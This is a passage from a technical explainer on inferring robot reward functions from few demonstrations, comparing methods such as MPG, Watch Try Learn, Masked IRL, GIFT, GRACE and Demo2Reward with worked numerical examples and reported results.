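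The theorem applies only above a minimum number of demonstrations, and a few-shot method may well have fewer. This minimum rises with the number of features and becomes very large if the environment provides little information about one of them. Another version of the theorem has no minimum but has larger constants. The theorem also gives less weight to errors that have little effect on behaviour in the demonstrated environment, but these errors can matter when the environment changes.

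### The part that more demonstrations cannot remove

Suppose the Gaussian example has a second unknown number. The first number affects behaviour in both environments, while the second affects it only in the evaluation environment, where its error adds to the first. If the demonstrated scene gives no information about the second number, its expected squared error stays at the prior variance of 1, so the gap is 1 whether there is one demonstration or a thousand. If the scene gives only weak information about it, with a noise variance of 40, the gap is 0.98 after one demonstration, 0.80 after ten and 0.67 after twenty. The reward can therefore fit the adaptation environment long before the gap closes.

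Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound with the same two parts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the true return lost in a new environment is at most

C/n + bias

where n is the total number of demonstrations and C grows with the number of independent aspects of the reward that the demonstrated environments reveal. The bias comes from aspects that matter in the new environment but that none of the demonstrated ones reveal. More demonstrations in the same environments leave it unchanged.

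Their experiments used random worlds with 20 states, all with the same reward but different dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments. In one type of test, all ten available environments differed from one another to a similar degree. In the other, the differences were uneven:

| Largest loss in unseen environments (× 100) | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
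|---|---|---|
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, environments chosen by the method | 2.86 | 12.63 |

Spreading a fixed total of 100 demonstrations over ten environments that differed by similar amounts reduced the loss by more than 80%. In a single environment, IRL did worse than copying the expert. An inferred reward is therefore not necessarily more robust than a copied policy, even with many demonstrations.

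The method in the last row collects each new demonstration in the environment expected to reveal the most about what is still uncertain. In a set of 100 mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The choice of environment made no difference when all the environments revealed the same information. These numbers do not carry over to SpriteWorld, where the goal moves, because only the walls moved in these mazes and the rewards stayed attached to particular squares.

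### What would move a threshold of ten demonstrations?

The Gaussian model gives a sense of how easily a threshold shifts. The table shows how many demonstrations it takes to bring the expected squared error down to 0.40, with one thing changed at a time:

| Change | Without a prior | With a prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Noise variance of 8 instead of 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Tasks vary half as much (variance 0.5) | 10 | 2 |
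| Prior mean wrong by 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Prior mean wrong by 3 | 10 | 21 |
| Target error of 0.20 instead of 0.40 | 20 | 16 |

If people replaced SpriteWorld's computed experts, the demonstrations would probably be noisier, so both meta-learning and IRL from scratch would need more of them. Meta-training on tasks more like the new one would reduce the number of demonstrations meta-learning needs, but wouldn't change the number IRL from scratch needs. If the new tasks and the meta-training tasks come from different distributions, meta-learning can need more demonstrations than IRL from scratch.

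The threshold also depends on how much each demonstration reveals about the reward. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses no earlier tasks, three demonstrations worked about as well as ten for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. For a third, Walker2d, the average return rose from 1,144 with three to 1,526 with ten. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) reports that success rises with the number of demonstrations of the new task and then levels off, at a point that differs between tasks. Longer demonstrations or more varied starting points would lower the threshold if they test more of the reward, while a reward with more unknowns would raise it.

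The threshold at which learning from scratch "catches up" also depends on the size of the test, because it is the point where the test can no longer detect a difference between the two methods. In the Gaussian model, a test with 32 held-out tasks misses the difference of 0.03 at K = 20. A test with 3,200 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.005 there and would easily detect it. The threshold would then move well past 20 without any change in either method.

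## What narrows the gap, and what does each remedy cost?

More demonstrations narrow the gap only when they come from scenes that reveal something new about the reward, and each one takes a person's time. Other remedies are to let the robot practice on its own, give it feedback on its attempts, make better use of earlier tasks, or use models pretrained on text and images.

### Practice in the new task's scenes

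MandRIL and PEMIRL infer a reward and then keep it fixed while an agent plans or trains with it. MPG (Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL), the method in *Generalize and Guide*, keeps updating the reward while the agent practises the new task in many layouts. MPG also needs recorded demonstrations of related tasks. Unlike PEMIRL, it does not require the agent to practise those tasks, so a laboratory could use recordings from kitchens it cannot rebuild.

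MPG's reward is the sum of two parts. One is a discriminator d, which takes a demonstration and estimates the probability that a given action in a given state came from an expert at the same task. In training, steps from the same task are positive examples, while steps from other tasks and from the agent's own practice are negative. The same step can be positive for one demonstration and negative for another, so a discriminator that ignores the demonstration will do badly, which guards against the memorisation problem.

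The discriminator gives little guidance far from anything an expert did, because its output is low in every direction. MPG therefore adds a function p(s) that estimates how far a state is from the nearest expert state. Training holds p near 0 on expert states and pushes it up on states from practice, on the condition that p falls by at most ζ in any single step. The highest p that meets this condition is ζ times the number of steps on the shortest known path to an expert state. The paper calls p "proximity", although larger values mean a greater distance. The reward for a step from s to s′ is

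R̃(s, a, s′) = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

The experiments used ζ = 0.001 and λ = 100. An agent 30 steps from the nearest expert state has p = 0.030. Moving one step closer lowers p to 0.029 and adds 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 to the reward, while moving one step further away subtracts 0.1. The discriminator adds between 0 and 1 to the reward.

If p stays fixed and there is no discounting, the proximity terms cancel along a trajectory except at its two ends, much as in potential shaping. They help an agent that has left the expert's route return to it. But p is about 0 everywhere on that route, so the reward for continuing to the goal has to come from the discriminator. An error in d can also spread to p, because MPG relabels practice states as expert states when d exceeds a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9.

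The paper compares MPG with nine other methods on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. The new task had two demonstrations in the maze, 25 in block stacking and between 2 and 25 for the arm. Each related task had 200. The table shows four of the nine tasks, with 95% confidence intervals over five random seeds:

| Success rate (%) | MPG | Best baseline on that task | PEMIRL |
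|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94.1 ± 3.6 | 96.0 ± 2.8 | 15.4 ± 8.4 |
| Block stacking | 61.6 ± 19.9 | 25.9 ± 43.9 | 0.7 ± 2.0 |
| Opening a drawer | 94.1 ± 2.2 | 66.4 ± 23.0 | 34.2 ± 11.7 |
| Locking a door | 57.6 ± 31.8 | 52.0 ± 16.7 | 15.4 ± 5.6 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 81.2 | 56.5 | 11.0 |

The 56.5% figure combines the results of whichever baseline did best on each task. The best single baseline, a form of behavioural cloning that takes a demonstration as input, averaged 40.7%. MPG's lead is large on average, but the intervals for door locking are too wide to show a difference there.

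PEMIRL's low score of 11.0% could result from underfitting just as well as from an overfitted reward. The paper attributes the score to meta-training, which required PEMIRL to learn one policy for all the tasks within a fixed training budget. The other methods started from a cloned policy, but PEMIRL could not, because its policy depends on a task code that cloning cannot train.

MPG's success rate at locking a door rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 5 to 25. Five demonstrations were enough for 80% success at pressing a button behind a wall, while block stacking and sliding a plate levelled off at about 60%. With 200 demonstrations, MPG averaged 85% on five tasks and three simpler baselines averaged 70%. According to the paper, MPG no longer has a clear advantage at that point.

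The number of related tasks mattered less. Block stacking improved when the number rose from two to four but not from four to eight, and lever pulling hardly changed. Without any related tasks, success in most environments fell to about the level achieved with the proximity reward alone.

MPG narrows the new-environment gap by having the agent practise across the full range of test layouts. This is an easier problem than SpriteWorld's, where a finished reward had to work in a layout the method had never used. The practice takes many simulation steps, and the agent must repeat it for every new task. The reward also cannot train a new policy from scratch, because it develops alongside one particular policy. A robot that moved to a house outside the practised range would have only its existing policy to plan with.

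### One attempt and a verdict

MPG's agent learns from practice which states it can reach, but it gets no new evidence about what the expert wanted, because it never receives the true reward. Suppose the toolbox and the plant from the earlier example now stand at opposite ends of the room. An agent that has wrongly inferred that the goal is to reach the plant can practise walking there indefinitely without discovering the mistake.

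*Watch, Try, Learn* (Zhou, Jang and colleagues, 2019) supplements the demonstration with one mark from the user. A first policy receives one demonstration and attempts the task in a rearranged scene. The user marks the attempt as a success or a failure. A second policy then receives the demonstration, the attempt and the mark, and makes another attempt. Meta-training fits both policies to the expert's actions in a different demonstration of the same task, so the second policy cannot do well just by repeating a successful attempt.

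The two policies have separate weights because, if they shared them, every update would change the first policy's attempts, and the second policy would need new ones to learn from. Earlier methods collected new attempts after each update, often hundreds of thousands in total. Zhou and colleagues instead train the first policy, freeze it and collect its attempts once. For the tasks with camera images, 1,500 attempts were enough.

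The main tests used a simulated gripper that had to press buttons, grasp, push, or pick up and place kitchenware. A person in virtual reality recorded 1,536 demonstrations of 768 tasks. Some tasks were deliberately ambiguous. For example, a push of the cup towards the teapot could mean "push the cup to the teapot" or "push the left object to the right one". The success rates on 40 held-out tasks with new objects, using object positions instead of images, were:

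| Method | Information about the new task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | None | 9% |
| Meta-learned imitation | One demonstration | 30% |
| Watch, Try, Learn | One demonstration, one marked attempt | 42% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 2,500 marked attempts | 39% |

One attempt added 12 percentage points and saved thousands of further attempts, although the robot still failed on more than half of the tasks. The comparison does not show whether a second demonstration would have helped more.

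It is also unclear how much of the gain came from a better idea of the goal, since an attempt can reveal how hard to push or where to grip as well as which object the user meant. In a simpler reaching experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave the agent different dynamics from the demonstrator's, so it learned which object to reach from the demonstration and how its own body moved from the attempt. Because the method learns a policy and no reward, it is hard to separate the effect of learning the goal from that of learning how to move.

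A mark carries at most one bit of information, and often less. If the robot walks to the plant and fails, the failure rules out "reach the plant" but leaves "reach the toolbox" and "reach that spot on the floor" as possible goals. If it drops the object halfway, the failure may reveal nothing about the goal, so Zhou and colleagues list making failed attempts more informative as future work. The user also has to watch the attempt, and the robot needs somewhere it can fail safely.

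### Getting more from earlier tasks

Feedback helps with one new task at a time. Meta-regularisation and task augmentation address the new-task gap by changing meta-training, so they apply to every later task without extra effort from the user. The evidence for them comes mainly from supervised learning, so they are promising but unproven for reward inference.

Meta-regularisation limits how much information the shared weights can store about individual meta-training tasks. Yin and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for memorisation. Each shared weight becomes a normal distribution, and the training loss gains a penalty

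β × D(q(θ)‖r(θ))

where q is the distribution of the weights, r is a fixed reference distribution, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength. If the reference has a standard deviation of 1 and the same mean, a weight that also has a standard deviation of 1 costs nothing. Narrowing it to 0.1 costs 1.8, and each further decimal place of precision costs another 2.3. Memorising the answer to every meta-training task takes many precise weights, so the penalty favours a general rule for using the new task's data. In Yin and colleagues' test with rotated objects, this reduced the error by more than half for both the gradient-based and the conditioning method.

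The main drawback is that β needs tuning. If β is too small, memorisation remains, and if it is too large, the weights cannot hold the general knowledge that meta-learning is meant to provide. Choosing β also requires validation tasks that differ from the meta-training tasks. For example, if every meta-training goal was a building, the validation goals could be characters.

Task augmentation creates new tasks by altering recorded ones. In SpriteWorld, one could swap the pictures of the factory and a marine in a scene where the expert walks to the factory. The same trajectory is then a valid demonstration of going to the marine, because the penalties depend only on each sprite's role. Mirroring the scene and the trajectory together is also valid, but changes only the layout and leaves the factory as the goal.

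The swap would help most in the earlier example of a narrow prior, where each scene contained a factory, a depot and a marine and all 1,000 goals were buildings. If every task gets one swapped copy with the marine as its goal, the prior probability of the marine rises from 0.1% to 50%. After one demonstration, the probability of the correct goal becomes:

| Correct goal | Original tasks | With swapped copies |
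|---|---|---|
| Marine | 2% | 95% |
| Factory | 95% | 87% |

The second row shows that if users really do want buildings nearly all the time, the augmented tasks make one demonstration less informative for almost everyone. Augmentation therefore requires judging which new tasks are plausible. It is also harder outside a game, because swapping a sofa for a table in a video may leave the person walking a route that nobody would choose around a table.

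### Keeping several plausible rewards

A robot can also keep a *posterior* instead of a single estimate of the reward. The posterior gives a probability to each reward that still fits the demonstrations, so the robot can account for the remaining uncertainty when it acts.

In the corridor example, the expert walked right to a red object, and the rewards "go to red" and "go right" fitted equally well. Suppose the object is now at the left end. The correct end is worth 10, and each of the three steps to either end costs 1. The robot can also stay where it is, or ask the person which end is correct, which costs 2:

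| Action | Return if "go to red" is right | Return if "go right" is right | Average if both are equally likely | Average if "go to red" is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk left | 7 | −3 | 2 | 6 |
| Walk right | −3 | 7 | 2 | −2 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then walk | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a single reward estimate, the predicted return is 7 at whichever end the estimate favors, so the robot never asks. With a posterior, the robot asks unless one reward is more than 80% likely. If nobody is there to ask and going to the wrong end loses 40 instead of 3, the robot should stay put unless one reward is more than 85% likely.

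The posterior matters here because the robot can ask a question or avoid a large loss. If it only had to choose an end and maximise its average return, it could do equally well by planning with the average of the two rewards. Averaging needs some care because doubling one reward would double its influence without changing the behaviour that is optimal under it.

The demonstration fits both rewards equally well, so the 50% or 90% in the table must come from the prior. If 999 of 1,000 earlier tasks had an object as their goal, the robot would be 99.9% sure of "go to red" and would walk left without asking, even for the rare person who wanted the right end. A posterior can reduce the harm from an ambiguous scene, but it includes any error in what the method learned from earlier tasks.

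The other drawback is computation. PEMIRL's encoder already gives a distribution over task codes, so one could sample ten codes and compare the behaviour they lead to. But that would require training ten new policies, which takes much more computation than planning in a small grid.

The closest evidence that tracking uncertainty helps comes from Villin and colleagues' mazes, where the method that chose demonstrations to reduce its uncertainty needed far fewer of them. In Zhou and colleagues' simpler approach, the first policy acts on its current best guess about the task, and the verdict on that attempt then corrects the guess.

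### Instructions that say what matters

People can often resolve an ambiguous demonstration in a few words. "Stay away from the laptop" rules out most of the accidental features that a reward might otherwise use. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a large language model to turn such an instruction into a mask, which marks each component of the state as relevant or irrelevant. They then add a penalty to the maximum entropy loss:

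L_mask = Σ over irrelevant components j of |r(s with noise added to component j) − r(s)|

This average over the demonstrated states is zero only if the reward does not depend on the irrelevant components. In the two-route house, weights of 0.5 for floor type and 0.5 for the side of the house fitted the demonstration as well as weights of 1 and 0. If the mask marks the side as irrelevant and the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, the mask penalty is 0.25 for the first pair and zero for the second. The instruction therefore favors the second pair, while further demonstrations in the same layout would fit both equally well.

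Hwang and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that hands a mug to a person near a table and a laptop. The state has 19 components, and each preference rewards, penalises or ignores each of five features, such as the distance to the laptop. They trained on 40 preferences, fine-tuned on 30 others and measured how often the learned reward ranked the better of two trajectories higher when the objects were in new positions. Their method matched or beat a reward network that received the instruction as an extra input, and that network needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. The test preferences combined the same five features in new ways, so the experiment measures a mild new-task gap as well as the effect of moved objects.

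Language models make mistakes with masks, particularly when the instruction is vague:

| Instruction | Share of marked components that were relevant | Share of relevant components that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, such as "stay away from the laptop" | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous, such as "stay away" | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 71% | 88% |

The language model clarifies an instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the expert detoured around the table, "stay away" probably refers to the table. Hwang and colleagues state that this improved all their measures, but in their reported results the share of relevant components marked fell slightly, from 91% to 88%. They also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which makes the downstream results somewhat optimistic.

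Such errors do less harm with the penalty than with deletion of the unmarked components, because demonstrations can outweigh a penalty but can't restore a deleted component. With masks from the language model, deletion performed poorly, especially with more demonstrations. On a real robot, with demonstrations from two experts, the penalty reduced the loss from choosing the wrong trajectory by 45% compared with the network that received only the instruction. Perfect masks would have reduced it by 59%.

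Comparisons, in which a person says which of two trajectories is better, are easier to give than demonstrations. But Hwang and colleagues note that each contains at most one bit of information about the reward, and that learning a single reward often takes thousands of them. Even with perfectly chosen questions, singling out one of 1,000 candidate rewards would take ten comparisons. A comparison can, however, target the exact ambiguity that a demonstration left open, such as the one between the toolbox and the plant.

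### Matching new objects to old ones

A mask helps when the objects stay the same, but it does not give a value to an object that was absent from training. GIFT, the method of Amin and colleagues, leaves the learned reward unchanged and uses a language model to describe the new scene in terms of objects from training. The language model first compares the demonstrations with ordinary trajectories and summarises the difference as an intention, such as "pack art supplies". It then classifies each new object by whether it serves that intention. If modelling clay does and a toothbrush does not, the reward scores the clay as it would the paintbrush from training and the toothbrush as a distractor.

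Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks, using more than 50 objects split between training and testing. They measured how often the reward ranked the right trajectory higher in a pair. GIFT beat the next-best method by about 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by about 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping a spill. The alternatives matched objects by appearance or description, so they tended to confuse paintbrushes with toothbrushes.

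GIFT addresses the new-environment gap and part of the new-domain gap, but it moves some of the ambiguity into the sentence that describes the goal. A demonstration with a paintbrush fits "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies" equally well, but only the first includes modelling clay. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may choose a description that is too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT has no calibrated confidence measure for holding back when its inference is uncertain. GIFT also needs accurate labels for every object, which SpriteWorld's reward networks did not need.

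### Rewards as code and tuned instructions

Pretrained models can also write the whole reward function. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a set of short Python programs that give high values to states from expert demonstrations and low values to states from random behaviour. A search then scores the programs with the adversarial IRL loss and selects good ones for the language model to revise. For each revision, the model receives the program, some states that the program scored badly and the values it gave them. The search keeps the best programs and repeats these steps.

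If a reward is written as code, a programmer can spot some kinds of overfitting by reading it, which isn't possible with a neural network. For example, the code might check for a red ball beside the agent or for the agent's position in row 5, and the programmer can expect only the first check to work in a new layout.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE in BabyAI, a set of randomly generated grid mazes with doors, keys and balls. With eight demonstrations per task, agents trained on its rewards succeeded nearly as often on most tasks as agents trained on the true reward. GAIL did worse on nearly all of them despite having 2,000 demonstrations. But GRACE needs states that a program can describe concisely. It struggled with a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers, and Sapora and colleagues recommend neural networks for images. GRACE also made about 2,000 calls to the language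 model for each of the four simulated robots, and it needs a new search for every task.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) uses a vision-language model to judge from images whether a robot has completed its task. Its method, Demo2Reward, tunes the model's instruction and leaves its weights unchanged. A second model proposes a new wording based on cases the first judged wrongly, and the search keeps that wording if it scores better on a few demonstrations. The simulated tests used three demonstrations per task. Cutting each demonstration off at every step gives many more clips, but they still show only three scenes.

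The score is the share of unfinished clips judged correctly plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips judged correctly. It gives priority to avoiding false rewards, which an agent can learn to exploit. On a task of picking up and placing a can, tuning had the following effect:

| | Unfinished clips wrongly rewarded | Finished clips correctly rewarded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 26.1% | 100% | 0.749 |
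| Tuned instruction | 0% | 68.8% | 1.007 |
| Never giving a reward | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |

A judge using the tuned instruction scores barely higher than one that never gives a reward, so the search can easily get stuck on that useless solution. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search several times from different starting points and with different models. The tuned judge also misses almost a third of successes, so an agent needs about 145 successes to collect 100 rewards. Success rates still rose by up to 40% in simulation, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as with a hand-written success test.

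The percentages in the table come from the clips used for tuning, so they don't measure generalisation. Some of the tuned instructions describe the scene incorrectly, such as calling a blue stick a "red stick", because the wording happened to suit how the model interpreted the images. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instruction could overfit if visual conditions change after the demonstrations, and they suggest recording from several cameras. A person also has to label when each demonstration succeeds.

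### Had the pretrained models seen the tests before?

In most of these experiments, "unseen" means unseen by the reward learner. Laptops, mugs and modelling clay must have appeared many times in the training data of GPT-4o, which Amin and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both used. Gumbsch and colleagues used two public robotics benchmarks with their official task descriptions. The results of these experiments therefore measure how well pretrained knowledge carries over to a robot, and they are more informative about ordinary household errands than about unusual ones.

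The demonstrations still matter despite this familiarity. Amin and colleagues tested a version of GIFT in which the language model matched objects without knowing the intention inferred from the demonstrations. This version did worse and often dismissed relevant objects, so GIFT's success did not come from the model's general knowledge alone.

Sapora and colleagues went further and built three BabyAI levels that do not exist in public repositories. Their main table includes two of them:

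| Success rate | True reward | GRACE's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seven public levels | 21% to 100% | Equal or slightly higher on every level |
| New level: place an object between two others | 9% | 9% |
| New level: open the matching door | 79% | 35% |

Agents rarely solved the placement level even with the true reward, so its results are uninformative. On the door level, agents using GRACE's reward succeeded less than half as often as those using the true reward. No such shortfall appears on the seven public levels. Familiarity with the public levels from pretraining could explain the difference, but so could a harder level or a reward that gives too little guidance along the way. On held-out data, GRACE's rewards perfectly separated expert states from random behaviour for all 20 levels, so that measure did not detect the failure.
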